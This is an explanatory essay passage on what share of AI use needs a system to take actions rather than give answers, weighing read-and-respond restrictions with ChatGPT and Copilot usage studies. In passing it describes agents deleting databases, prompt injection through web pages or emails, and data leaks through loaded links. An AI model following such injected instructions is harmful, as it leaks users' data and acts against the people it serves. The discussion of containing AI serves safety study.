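# How much AI use requires actions rather than answers

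## What counts as an answer, an output and an action

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot reached the public as chatbots that answered typed questions with text. The same products can now also operate other software, so they can send an email or make a payment when asked. Some researchers would prefer powerful systems to only read and respond, leaving people to carry out every action. How much people would lose under such a rule depends on how much of today's AI use requires the system to act, and measuring that share means first defining what counts as an action.

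Suppose the manager of an online shop types "deal with this customer's refund". One system explains that returns close after 30 days and this customer wrote on day 40, but faulty goods are an exception and the kettle arrived cracked. Another drafts a polite reply granting the refund, which the manager can correct and send. A third opens the shop's payment account, returns the £60, closes the order and emails the customer.

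The explanation is an answer, meaning information, advice or explanation given to the user as text or speech. The draft is an output, meaning anything the system produces for the user to use, such as a letter, a table, an image or a block of code. (Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls these artifacts.) Returning the £60 is an action, meaning a step by which the system itself changes something outside its reply. The manager decides whether to act on an answer or an output and carries out the step, but reads about an action only after the system has taken it. All three responses concern the same topic, so a study that reports only how many conversations were about customer service doesn't show whether the system took any action in them.

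NIST, the US government's standards agency, made nearly the same distinction when it asked the public for advice on security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself, but not chatbots that nobody has set up to act on their own.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps with tools to complete a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the system plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask something. A tool call is a request the system makes to an outside program, such as a search engine or a payment service. In Anthropic's example of a batch of travel expenses, Claude can read a receipt without tools but needs them to file it.

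An AI system can be an agent without taking actions, and a simple chatbot can take them. An agent that reads a hundred web pages and writes a report has taken many steps but may have changed nothing, while a chatbot that books a restaurant table with one tool call has acted. A read-and-respond restriction, which lets a system take in information and reply but not act, would forbid the booking and could permit the research.

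### Why anyone would restrict AI to responses

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain how a tool differs from an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take, alter or ignore. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents differ by one line of instructions. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have, but a tool then reports that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent executes it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced system run this way could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

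The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had been discussing a similar idea, the oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They were less hopeful than Karnofsky, and thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about whether the system giving the answers has goals. Karnofsky objected that the oracle, as usually described, was an agent in a box with its own goals, whereas a tool has none. A system with goals can pursue them through its answers by influencing the people who read them.

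The fullest recent version comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that a dangerous loss of human control requires all three, so removing any one would avert most of the risk. They propose a "Scientist AI", designed to have no goals and very few affordances, that would build theories of how the world works and give probabilities for answers to questions.

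Restricting an existing product to reading and responding reduces its affordances but doesn't remove whatever goal-directedness it acquired in training. Some affordances also remain because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even a system in a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who talk to it. The safety case for restricting today's chatbots is therefore weaker than the case for Scientist AI.

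*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes incidents in which agents used by real businesses deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The agents could do this because people had given them tools that take irreversible actions. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. A system without action tools can still mislead its user, but it cannot take a harmful action itself, such as transferring money.

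The most common objection is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen uses the Google Maps example to argue that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions. Branwen also cites Amdahl's law. If the human part of a job takes half the time, speeding up the machine's part can at most double the speed of the whole job. As the machine's part gets faster, the human's part takes up a larger share of the total time, and the temptation to remove the human grows.

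This seems right about the direction of the pressure, but it gives little indication of the size. An explanation is enough for someone who wanted to know the refund policy, while someone with 150 refunds to issue still has nearly all the work left to do after reading one. How much AI use is of each kind is a question of fact.

### Three strengths of restriction

"Read and respond" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in what they would cost.

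The strictest version is text only. The system receives what the user types, pastes or says, and replies. To get help with the refund, the manager has to find the order and the policy and paste them in.

A looser version also allows read-only search and read-only access to the user's files, so the system can find the order itself. Products already separate permissions in roughly this way. Anthropic, for example, lets a user decide that Claude may always read a calendar but must ask before sending anyone an invitation. Enforcing the separation is harder. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only, and treats an unmarked tool as able to modify things. Its maintainers stress that the mark is a hint. A dishonest developer can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so a rule that relied on labels would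 restrict only honest developers. For a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which means running software where it cannot reach anything else.

The loosest version adds computation in a sealed workspace. The system may run code, build a spreadsheet or test a program on a machine with no outside connection, which the provider wipes afterwards. Only the reply and any attached outputs leave the machine.

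OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* comes close to the loosest restriction. This ChatGPT setting limits web search to stored copies of pages, switches off agent mode and stops code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor from reaching the network. Users can still upload files and have ChatGPT work on them. On personal accounts, it also blocks changes made through connected apps when those changes conflict with its protections. OpenAI built it to prevent data theft, not to contain runaway AI, and considers it unnecessary for most users. A company can therefore offer something like the loosest restriction to ordinary customers, though OpenAI made it optional and left network access unchanged in Codex, its coding agent, where actions matter a great deal.

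Lockdown Mode also switches off deep research, a feature that searches the web at length and writes a report. Under the definitions above, the report is an output and the searching is reading, but the feature is switched off because live searching also sends requests out.

### Hard cases

A web request counts as an action if it changes a remote record, for example by cancelling a booking, whatever the request's official type. Web standards class some types of request as "safe", meaning that the sender is asking only to read. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that this is a convention the application on the server has to honour. A badly built shop can place an order in response to a "safe" request. Even a well-built one may log the visit, but a log entry should not count as an action, because then all browsing would. A system on the live web cannot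 always tell beforehand whether a request will be an action. This problem does not arise with stored copies of pages.

*A search query can reveal private data.* If a lawyer asks about a client's dispute and the system searches for the client's name beside the allegation, an outside search company then has both. Attackers can cause worse leaks. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can itself contain information, so a model that obeys hidden instructions may give away private details just by loading a link or an image, with nothing unusual in the chat. OpenAI's remedy is to automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web, and otherwise to try another site or warn the user.

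Whether a tool is dangerous in this way depends on which other tools it is combined with. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. A tool that searches email provides access to private data, but it may do no harm until someone adds the channel. Strictly, disclosing data to a third party is an action, because it has an irreversible effect outside the reply. Ordinary search still counts as reading here, because a provider can serve it from a stored index. The results may be less current, and OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode they may be stale or missing.

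*Code run to check a sum.* A model that adds up a column of figures by running a few lines of code changes nothing that lasts, provided the workspace is sealed and the provider wipes it. The sum is an answer, and the code is a way of getting it right. Code run on the manager's own laptop, with access to the shop's files and the internet, could do almost anything. The difference depends on where the code runs. A text-only rule forbids running code in either place, which reduces accuracy with no obvious gain in safety over allowing it only in the sealed workspace.

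ChatGPT can save a memory, such as a note that the user is vegetarian, and use it next month. This counts as an action under a literal reading of the definition, because the note outlasts the reply. It doesn't count under NIST's wording, because the note stays inside the system, and OpenAI leaves memory on in Lockdown Mode. Bengio and colleagues would be stricter. They hold that a system needs some persistent state to maintain a goal, and they want Scientist AI to treat every query afresh. On balance, memory belongs with responses, since it changes only later replies to the same person. Anyone who wants the restriction for Bengio's reasons should still ban memory, and would probably lose little, since the user can repeat the fact.

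*An image returned to the user.* A generated logo is an output, in principle no different from a paragraph. A literal text-only rule would exclude it, but the safety argument gives no reason to do so, and "text" can reasonably include anything the model makes and places in the reply. An image that the system fetches from a website raises the web-request problem again. OpenAI makes the same distinction in Lockdown Mode, which keeps image generation but limits images from the web.

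Suppose the shop connects its drafting system to a mail program that sends every draft after five minutes. The model still only writes text, but customers receive letters that no employee has read. Bengio and colleagues admit that their own design, Scientist AI, has this weakness. Someone could build an agent by combining it with software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next, carries out the reply and feeds back the result.

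A restriction on the model alone is therefore nearly useless. It has to cover the model together with the software around it, which is also how NIST defines an agent system. The working test for an output is whether a person decides on each item before it takes effect. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software-security group OWASP, describes an email assistant that attackers could turn against its owner. One of its remedies is to have the user review each message and press send, which keeps the draft an output. A user who presses send without looking still technically complies, and Branwen expects that to become more common as people come to trust the systems.

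### The quantity to estimate

Most tasks lose some of their value under a restriction without losing all of it. If the system may not issue the refund, it can still work out the amount and write the letter, and the manager makes the payment. Retention is the fraction of a task's value that remains when the system may only respond and a person must do the rest. At 1 the restriction costs nothing. At 0 the user might as well not have asked. The surviving share is then the average retention across all AI use, with each task weighted by some measure of its importance:

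surviving share = sum of (weight × retention) ÷ sum of weights

Here are four invented tasks from the same shop, with invented retentions under the loosest restriction. The hours are what an unrestricted system would save.

| Task | Retention | Equal weight | Hours saved | Hours × retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a clause in the refund policy | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Summarise the month's complaints | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
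| Repair a fault in the checkout software | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Issue 150 overdue refunds | 0.2 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Total | 2.6 | 4 | 10.0 | 3.62 |

With equal weights, the surviving share is 2.6 ÷ 4, or 65%. Weighting the same tasks and retentions by hours saved gives 3.62 ÷ 10, or 36%. The second figure is lower because, in this shop, the jobs that need actions are also the long ones. If the policy question had instead saved six hours of legal reading and the refunds only 0.2, the hours-weighted share would be 83%.

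A cruder method sorts tasks by whether they need an action, so retention can only be 1 or 0. Here the explanation and the summary would score 1, and the repair and the refunds would score 0. The retained share is then 50% by count and 10% by hours. Much of the available evidence uses this method, and it will understate retention wherever a person could finish the job from a good draft.

A stricter restriction lowers retention. If the model is limited to text, someone has to paste in every complaint, and the model cannot test its repair. If this lowers retention to 0.5 for the summary and 0.3 for the repair, the surviving share drops to 50% when tasks are weighted equally and 27% when they are weighted by hours. All these calculations hold the mix of tasks fixed, although people under a restriction would surely change what they asked for.

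No study has measured retention across AI use as a whole, so the estimates have to come from research done for other purposes, and a few of its terms recur. To label conversations, researchers typically have a language model assign each one in a large sample to a category from a list, so that people don't have to read private messages. For work tasks, the list often comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, tasks and work activities. Stein uses O\*NET to sort agent tools by the kind of job they serve, and also divides them into tools that perceive, reason or act. Providers count the text going into and coming out of a model in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. An API is the interface through which a company's own software calls a model without a chat window. The automatically sent draft becomes important in API traffic, because a program receives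 the model's text and the provider's logs may not show whether a person ever looked at it.

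## Asking, doing and expressing in ChatGPT messages

OpenAI's own message data provides some of the best public evidence on what people want from a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 1.1 million messages by what the user wanted and found that 40% asked ChatGPT to do something. A chatbot limited to reading and responding could probably still handle nearly all of these requests, because "doing" in this study mostly means writing something for the user.

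### How the researchers sorted the messages

The authors work at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. They drew conversations at random from logged-in users of ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025, then picked one message from each, so long conversations were no more likely to be sampled than short ones. They excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, closed or banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of having their messages used for training. Even with these exclusions, the sample represents a large amount of use, since by July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users sending about 18 billion messages a week.

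Nobody on the team read the messages. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and then a language model, GPT-5-mini, labeled each message. The model's input included up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The input did not include ChatGPT's reply to the message, so the label records what the user wanted but not whether ChatGPT took an action in response.

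The model's instructions define three intents. Asking covers requests for facts or guidance to help the user understand something or make a better decision, such as "Who was president after Lincoln?" or what to look for in a health plan. Doing messages "request that ChatGPT perform tasks for the user", and the model should choose this label when a message includes "requests for output that is created primarily by the model". Expressing covers messages that are "neither asking for information, nor for the chatbot to perform a task", such as a greeting.

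To test the model's labels, three people classified 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations shared with users' consent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.74 against the people's most common label (95% interval 0.64 to 0.83), while pairs of people averaged 0.60 with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the most common of three labels is less erratic than any one person's.

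Most of the disagreements were between asking and doing, and the classifier labelled messages as doing somewhat more often than the human labellers did. If the same happens with ChatGPT's own messages, the true share of doing is a bit below 40%. But the check covered only 149 messages, while the classifier labelled more than a million, and the human labellers didn't see the chatbot's replies either.

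### What people asked for

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. The paper's conclusion gives expressing as 1%, which must be an error, since the three shares would then add up to only 90%. Among messages that seemed related to paid work, nearly 56% were doing, 35% asking and 9% expressing.

Nearly 35% of all work messages were both doing and writing. That is about five-eighths of the doing at work, although the paper's introduction says nearly three-quarters, which doesn't match the paper's own figures. In a Harvard University article (2025), the economist David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, explained that most of the writing "isn't just writing". People were summarising documents, critiquing opinion pieces, cutting 1,000 words to 800 or translating a text into Farsi. About two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text that users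 had supplied.

During the study, doing fell from about 46% of messages in July 2024 to 34.6% by late June 2025. Over the same period, asking rose from about 46% to 51.6%, and expressing rose from just under 8% to 13.8%.

The growth of personal use explains part of the decline in the doing share. Work messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues report that doing messages were split about evenly between work and non-work, which implies that roughly 31% of non-work messages were doing, compared with 56% of work messages. At those rates, a 20-point shift from work to non-work use would lower the overall doing share by about 5 points, out of an actual fall of about 11.

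Programming may explain some of the rest. Technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages to around 5%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API, to AI built into code editors and to agents such as Codex. If so, people were still asking AI for code, but through tools the study didn't cover.

The number of doing messages rose even as their share fell. ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Based on the shares above, doing messages grew from roughly 210 million a day to 910 million, and asking messages from 210 million to nearly 1.4 billion.

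Chatterji and colleagues also matched messages to the work activities in O\*NET. They found that about 58% of work messages fell under two broad functions. One is obtaining, documenting and interpreting information, and the other is making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively. The version of the paper dated 15 September 2025 gives 57.9%, the sum of seven listed activities, but one of them, working with computers (7.7%), belongs to neither function. Without it, the total is about 50%. The 81% sometimes cited for the same finding comes from another version of the paper.

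Whichever total is right, it is a poor measure of actions, because the classifier had to choose the activity that the user was trying to accomplish, whoever carried it out. O\*NET's list includes "Purchase goods or services" and "Schedule appointments", but a shop manager's question about which printer to buy could receive the first label without ChatGPT buying anything. The labels are also much less reliable than the three intents. Two people who sorted 100 messages into O\*NET's broad activities reached a kappa of only 0.36.

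The O\*NET results matter more for an argument about value. Chatterji and colleagues think that ChatGPT helps workers mainly by supporting their decisions, and they note that people in highly paid professional jobs do relatively more asking. In computer-related occupations, 47% of work messages were asking, compared with 32% in non-professional ones. If they are right, uses that need only an answer account for more of the value than of the messages, so a restriction would lose less value than one would estimate by counting messages. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure value, so a message that saves five minutes counts as much as one that saves a day. Asking messages also got better ratings from users, though part of that result relies on an automatic measure of satisfaction that barely agreed with human judges (a kappa of 0.14).

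### Whether doing means acting

Suppose the manager of the online shop types "draft a reply granting this refund" or "return the £60 and close the order". The classifier would label both messages as doing, although ChatGPT would respond to the first with an output and to the second with an action.

Some of OpenAI's wording encourages the stronger reading. In the data dictionary for its later releases, OpenAI calls the three intents "asks", "do-actions" and "expressions". OpenAI's August 2026 post *From asking to doing* presents the same classification as evidence of a technology "moving beyond answers and into action".

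The instructions that the classifier followed point the other way. They give five examples of doing:

- rewriting an email to make it more formal
- drafting a report
- laying out a project timeline in a table
- extracting companies, people and dates from a text into a CSV file
- writing the configuration files for an app

In each case ChatGPT can put the whole result in its reply. Deming and colleagues describe doing as producing "output that can be plugged into a production process". By that description, someone other than ChatGPT puts the output to use.

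The researchers' 24 detailed topics also fit this reading, since none of them is for sending, booking, buying or operating other software. The topic for products covers questions such as "Recommend a good laptop under $1000". An instruction to order the laptop would have to go there or into "other", which the researchers told the classifier should be "pretty rare". They mention web search and image generation as features added to ChatGPT, but say that exchanging text remained the most typical interaction.

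It helps to divide doing into three parts, which a restriction would treat differently.

In some "doing" messages, the user only wants text back, such as emails, summaries, translations, tables or code. These clearly make up the largest part of doing at work, where writing alone accounts for about five-eighths and much of the rest is code. A text-only system could still handle all of them, although the code may be worse if the system can't run it.

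*Files and images returned to the user.* The study's multimedia topic covers pictures, slides, spreadsheets and video, but also questions about images users upload. It grew from 2% of messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, so requests for files and images were probably no more than about 7% of all messages. The loosest restriction, which includes a sealed workspace, would still allow both pictures and spreadsheets.

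The study gives no count of actions, meaning changes made outside ChatGPT's reply. A message asking for such a change would be classified as "doing", but no label separates it from a request for a poem.

Because the last part is unknown, the paper can only give bounds. Let *D* be the share of messages that are doing and *r* their average retention. If asking and expressing messages keep all of their value, and every message has equal weight, then:

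surviving share = 1 − *D* × (1 − *r*)

| Average retention of doing messages | All messages, whole study | All messages, late June 2025 | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all doing is lost) | 60% | 65% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| 1 (nothing is lost) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The row for 0.9 would apply if one in ten doing messages needed a change elsewhere and lost all its value without that change. That share is an illustration, and it seems high for messages sent in 2024 and early 2025.

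The definition of doing supports the upper bound. The 60% figure would be right only if a read-and-respond restriction let ChatGPT explain how to make an email more formal but stopped it from returning the formal version. No read-and-respond restriction does this, and it would be hard to enforce even on a system built only to answer questions, because the user could ask "What would a more formal version of this email look like?" and get the same draft.

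Both ends of the range call for caution. A text-only restriction would also affect asking messages. Someone asking what is happening in the Middle East right now needs a system that can search, and the study's figures don't show how many answers relied on searching. The lower bound also counts expressing messages as surviving use, although Chatterji and colleagues consider them to have "little or no economic content". Leaving them out lowers the bound from 60% to 55% overall, and from 44% to 38% at work.

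A bigger problem with the upper bound is that people mostly ask a product for things they believe it can do. For most of the study, ChatGPT returned only text, so few users had reason to ask it to issue a refund. This is partly why nearly all of their requests would survive. The result is a fair guide to what users in 2024 and 2025 would have lost, but it doesn't reliably show what they would want from a system that could act.

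### The series since June 2025

OpenAI has continued the measurement in Signals, a public data series it introduced in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The October release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), covers July 2024 to September 2026. It applies the paper's classifier instructions to a sample of one million messages a month.

The series covers only individual accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical use as a result. One would most expect to find AI taking actions in those kinds of use.

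Signals and the paper give different figures for the same months. In Search Engine Journal's comparison, *ChatGPT Data* (2026), seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of messages in the paper, but only from 16.7% to 18.3% in Signals. The two sample messages differently, since the paper took one per conversation, but OpenAI hasn't explained the gap. OpenAI also revises earlier months of Signals with each release. A difference of a few points between a 2025 figure from the paper and a 2026 figure from Signals may therefore not reflect any change in use.

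OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows the September 2026 shares of the three intents only in charts. The series reports intents separately for work and non-work messages, so an overall share has to combine the two. The paper's split for late June 2025 (51.6% asking, 34.6% doing and 13.8% expressing) is still the latest overall one that OpenAI has stated in text.

The August post does allow a rough ceiling on doing in 2026. In it, OpenAI reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. According to Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, work made up 32.2% of messages in September 2026. If *w* is the share of work messages that are doing, the share outside work must be below *w*/2, which gives:

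overall doing share < 0.322 × *w* + 0.678 × *w*/2 ≈ 0.66 × *w*

If doing still makes up 56% of work messages, it accounts for less than 37% of all messages, and at least 63% of use would remain without it. If doing has risen to 70% of work messages, it still accounts for less than 47% of all messages.

The post's figure compares work with non-work use in the same period, so it doesn't test whether people have switched from asking to doing over time, as the title "From asking to doing" suggests. The gap was already present in the 2025 paper, where work messages were about 1.8 times as likely as other messages to be doing messages. The ratio could pass 2 because the share of doing messages rises at work or falls outside it.

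The share of doing messages fell in the year to June 2025, the only period with stated figures over time. The mix of topics since then gives indirect evidence, because in the paper doing was concentrated in writing and multimedia, asking in practical guidance and seeking information, and expressing in self-expression. The topic shares below come from Signals, with the last row calculated as the remainder.

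| Topic | Leans towards | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Doing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia | Doing | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | Asking and doing | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Practical guidance | Asking | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | Asking | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Self-expression and other | Expressing | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Writing and multimedia together fell from 36% of messages to 30%, while the two topics that lean towards asking rose from 43% to 48%. Unless doing requests have become much more common within each topic, doing is a smaller share of ChatGPT messages than it was in mid-2024. The direction since mid-2025 is less clear, because writing has fallen about four more points from 25.7% in June 2025, but people have also asked for more images.

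The evidence about work is similar. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use but had declined. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while computer tasks fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Making decisions and solving problems was the largest activity, at 21.6%.

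So the title is probably wrong about the mix of messages in individual ChatGPT accounts, but it may be right about how people use AI in general. OpenAI thinks Codex is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Someone who stops pasting code into a chat and lets an agent edit the files has moved from outputs to actions, but this appears in Signals only as fewer messages about programming.

The upper bound is also weaker for 2026 than for the period the paper covers. ChatGPT now has an agent mode and can make changes through connected apps, so some of the messages that Signals counts as doing must end in an action. The intent labels don't distinguish these messages, because the classifier follows the same instructions as before and puts a restaurant booking in the same category as a rewritten email. Counting them would require checking what ChatGPT did after each message, including which tools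 it called.

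## User goals and AI work activities in Microsoft Copilot

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. It labelled each conversation once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what the AI did to help. The ChatGPT figures, by contrast, come from a classifier that was not given ChatGPT's reply to the message it was labelling.

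They call the second label the "AI action", which is easy to misread because it covers any work activity the AI performs, including explaining something. "AI activity" is a clearer name, and it reserves "action" for changes outside the reply.

### Two labels for one conversation

The labelling model's instructions include two examples. In the first, a user asks for help with a computer issue and the chatbot suggests fixes. The user's goal is "Resolve computer problems", while the AI's activity is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". In the second, a user asks the chatbot to spellcheck a research paper and it corrects a few words, so both labels are "Edit written materials or documents". The AI's activity is not labelled as writing research papers, even if that was the user's larger aim.

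The labels for user goals and AI activities both come from O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broad enough to apply to many occupations. GPT-4o first summarised the user's goal and the AI's activity in O\*NET's style, with four rewordings of each. A program then ranked all 332 activities by how similar their titles were to these summaries, and GPT-4o went down the list twenty at a time, deciding whether each one applied. A typical conversation matched about three user goals and six AI activities. Tomlinson and colleagues divided each conversation's weight equally among its labels, so that conversations with many labels didn't count for more.

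The most common user goals were learning and communicating, followed by explaining things to others and writing. The AI's most common activities had titles beginning with verbs such as "provide", "explain", "teach", "assist" and "respond", and communicating or explaining information made up more than half of the total. In 40% of conversations, the labels for the user's goals and the AI's activities did not overlap at all. In 96%, the labels that applied to only one side outnumbered those that applied to both.

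The 40% is broader than the share of conversations in which the user needed something the chatbot couldn't do. It would include the computer example even if the user fixed the fault in a minute. It would also include a conversation in which someone wants to learn and the chatbot teaches, even though the user needs nothing more. Labelling noise probably adds to the figure, since the 332 categories overlap and the model can give the same thing different, neighbouring titles.

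The labels are quite noisy. Three of the researchers labelled 195 conversations by hand and kept 100 of them for a final test. On that test set, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between pairs of people was 0.41 to 0.58 for user goals and 0.49 to 0.57 for AI activities. Kappa between the model and the same people was 0.35 to 0.44 for goals and 0.34 to 0.53 for activities. Raw agreement was above 90%, but only because almost every activity is an obvious "no" for any given conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues note that there is often a case both for and against a label. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but small differences between individual activities mean little.

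### Completion, scope and the applicability score

The study's main product is a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation, and it's worth seeing why the score can't stand in for retention. For each side of the conversation, it combines four quantities:

- *Coverage.* An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the total on that side.
- *Completion* is the share of conversations with that activity in which a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the AI had completed the user's task.
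- *Scope* starts from the ability the AI showed in the conversation. GPT-4o estimated how much of all the work under that activity the AI could assist with (for goals) or perform (for AI activities), on six levels from "none" to "complete". The measure is the share of conversations rated "moderate" or higher.
- The *weight* is the activity's importance within the occupation, based on O\*NET's surveys of workers. An occupation's weights add up to 1.

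The score for an occupation is then:

score = sum over covered activities of (completion × scope × weight)

Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this once for goals and once for AI activities, leaving physical tasks out of the second calculation, and average the two. Interpreters and translators come top. Covered activities make up 98% of their weighted work, average completion is 0.883 and average scope is 0.568, and the three multiply to the reported score of 0.49. (For most occupations the product is only approximate, because the score adds up activities one by one.)

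An interpreter's score of 49% doesn't mean that AI can do 49% of the job, or that 49% of AI's value would survive a restriction. The score depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold. One could conclude that almost nobody has half their work covered by requiring 1% of chat activity instead, or that almost everybody does by requiring only 0.01%. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only to compare occupations.

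Completion looks closer to retention, and it was high, averaging between 0.80 and 0.94 in every major group of occupations. This is strong evidence that a response is usually enough only if a completed task means an achieved goal. For example, someone who asks how to cancel a booking and gets the right steps has arguably had the task completed, but the booking still stands.

People also disagree about what counts as completion. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) had two people apply the same three completion labels to 300 public chatbot conversations, and their kappa was only 0.25. The model's kappas against them were 0.29 and 0.12. Many of the disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as one where the user just typed "Hi". The measure is still informative, because activities with higher completion rates also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings, with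 a correlation above 0.75.

Scope ratings are also noisy. The model's ratings differed from people's by an average of 1.06 levels for goals and 1.23 for AI activities, compared with 0.94 and 1.05 between people and 1.94 for random ratings. Still, scope was consistently higher for goals than for AI activities, so the chatbot could assist with a larger part of people's work than it could perform itself. This result bears directly on a read-and-respond restriction, but it is what one would expect of a product that mostly returned text, and it is little evidence about a product with tools.

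### Sorting the commonest AI activities

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft study, gives figures for individual activities. It applies nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 in M365 Copilot Chat, the workplace version of Copilot. It estimates that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work.

The table shows the eight most common AI activities and five of the activities that tied at about 2%. Some titles are shortened. Neither Microsoft paper sorts activities into answers, outputs and actions, so the last column is inferred from the titles and from what a chat window normally returns.

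| AI activity | Share of AI activity | Share of user goals | What completes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 16% | 22% | Output |
| Provide information to customers | 9% | 1% | Answer |
| Communicate project details | 5% | 3% | Output, doubtful |
| Prepare informational or instructional materials | 5% | 3% | Output |
| Read materials to inform work | 5% | 3% | Answer |
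| Explain technical details of products or services | 4% | 2% | Answer |
| Advise on the design or use of technologies | 3% | under 0.5% | Answer |
| Assist individuals with paperwork | 3% | under 0.5% | Output, doubtful |
| Advise on products or services | 2% | under 0.5% | Answer |
| Assist others to access services or resources | 2% | under 0.5% | Answer, doubtful |
| Compile records, documentation or other data | 2% | 2% | Output, doubtful |
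| Prepare reports of operational activities | 2% | 2% | Output |
| Respond to customer problems or inquiries | 2% | 1% | Answer, doubtful |

These 13 activities cover about 60% of what the AI did. When they are sorted this way, outputs account for 33 percentage points, answers for 27 and actions for none.

In the activity "Provide information to customers", the customer is usually the user, because the labelling model treats the chatbot as an employee serving whoever is typing. This is also why the activity is nine times as common among the AI's work activities as among users' goals.

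Editing matters most because it is the largest entry. In a chat, the edited text is an output because Copilot returns it in the reply for the user to paste elsewhere. If Copilot changed the stored file itself, the edit would be an action but would have the same label. Counts and colleagues included chats in a side pane next to a document but excluded use of Copilot directly on the document or email, where such edits are most likely.

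Communicating project details could mean telling the user about a project, drafting an update or posting the update to colleagues. Drafting seems most likely, since so much of the product's use is writing. Assisting with paperwork is an output if the AI writes the entries on a form and an action if it submits the form. Compiling records could mean putting a table in the reply or adding rows to a company database. Responding to a customer's problem is an answer if the user is the customer, an output if the user is an employee who wants a draft, and an action if the AI sends the response. Helping someone access a service usually means explaining where to apply, but it could mean applying for them.

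If every doubtful case, including editing, were resolved the other way, actions would account for 30 of the 60 points. Judging by the labels alone, the share of actions could therefore be anywhere from zero to half, and it takes knowledge of the product to place it near the bottom of that range. Titles can also mislead in the other direction. In the Bing data, "Distribute materials, supplies, or resources" was 11 times as common among AI activities as among goals, although a chatbot can't hand out supplies.

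The activities that most clearly require an action hardly appear in the M365 data. Purchasing goods, executing financial transactions and scheduling appointments each round to zero, both as AI activities and as user goals.

### Whether the logs show low demand or missing supply

Someone who wanted to show that a restriction would cost little could argue from these figures as follows:

1. In chat logs, AI overwhelmingly gives people information and text.
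2. What people bring to a chatbot is a fair sample of what they want from AI.
3. So people seldom want AI to act.

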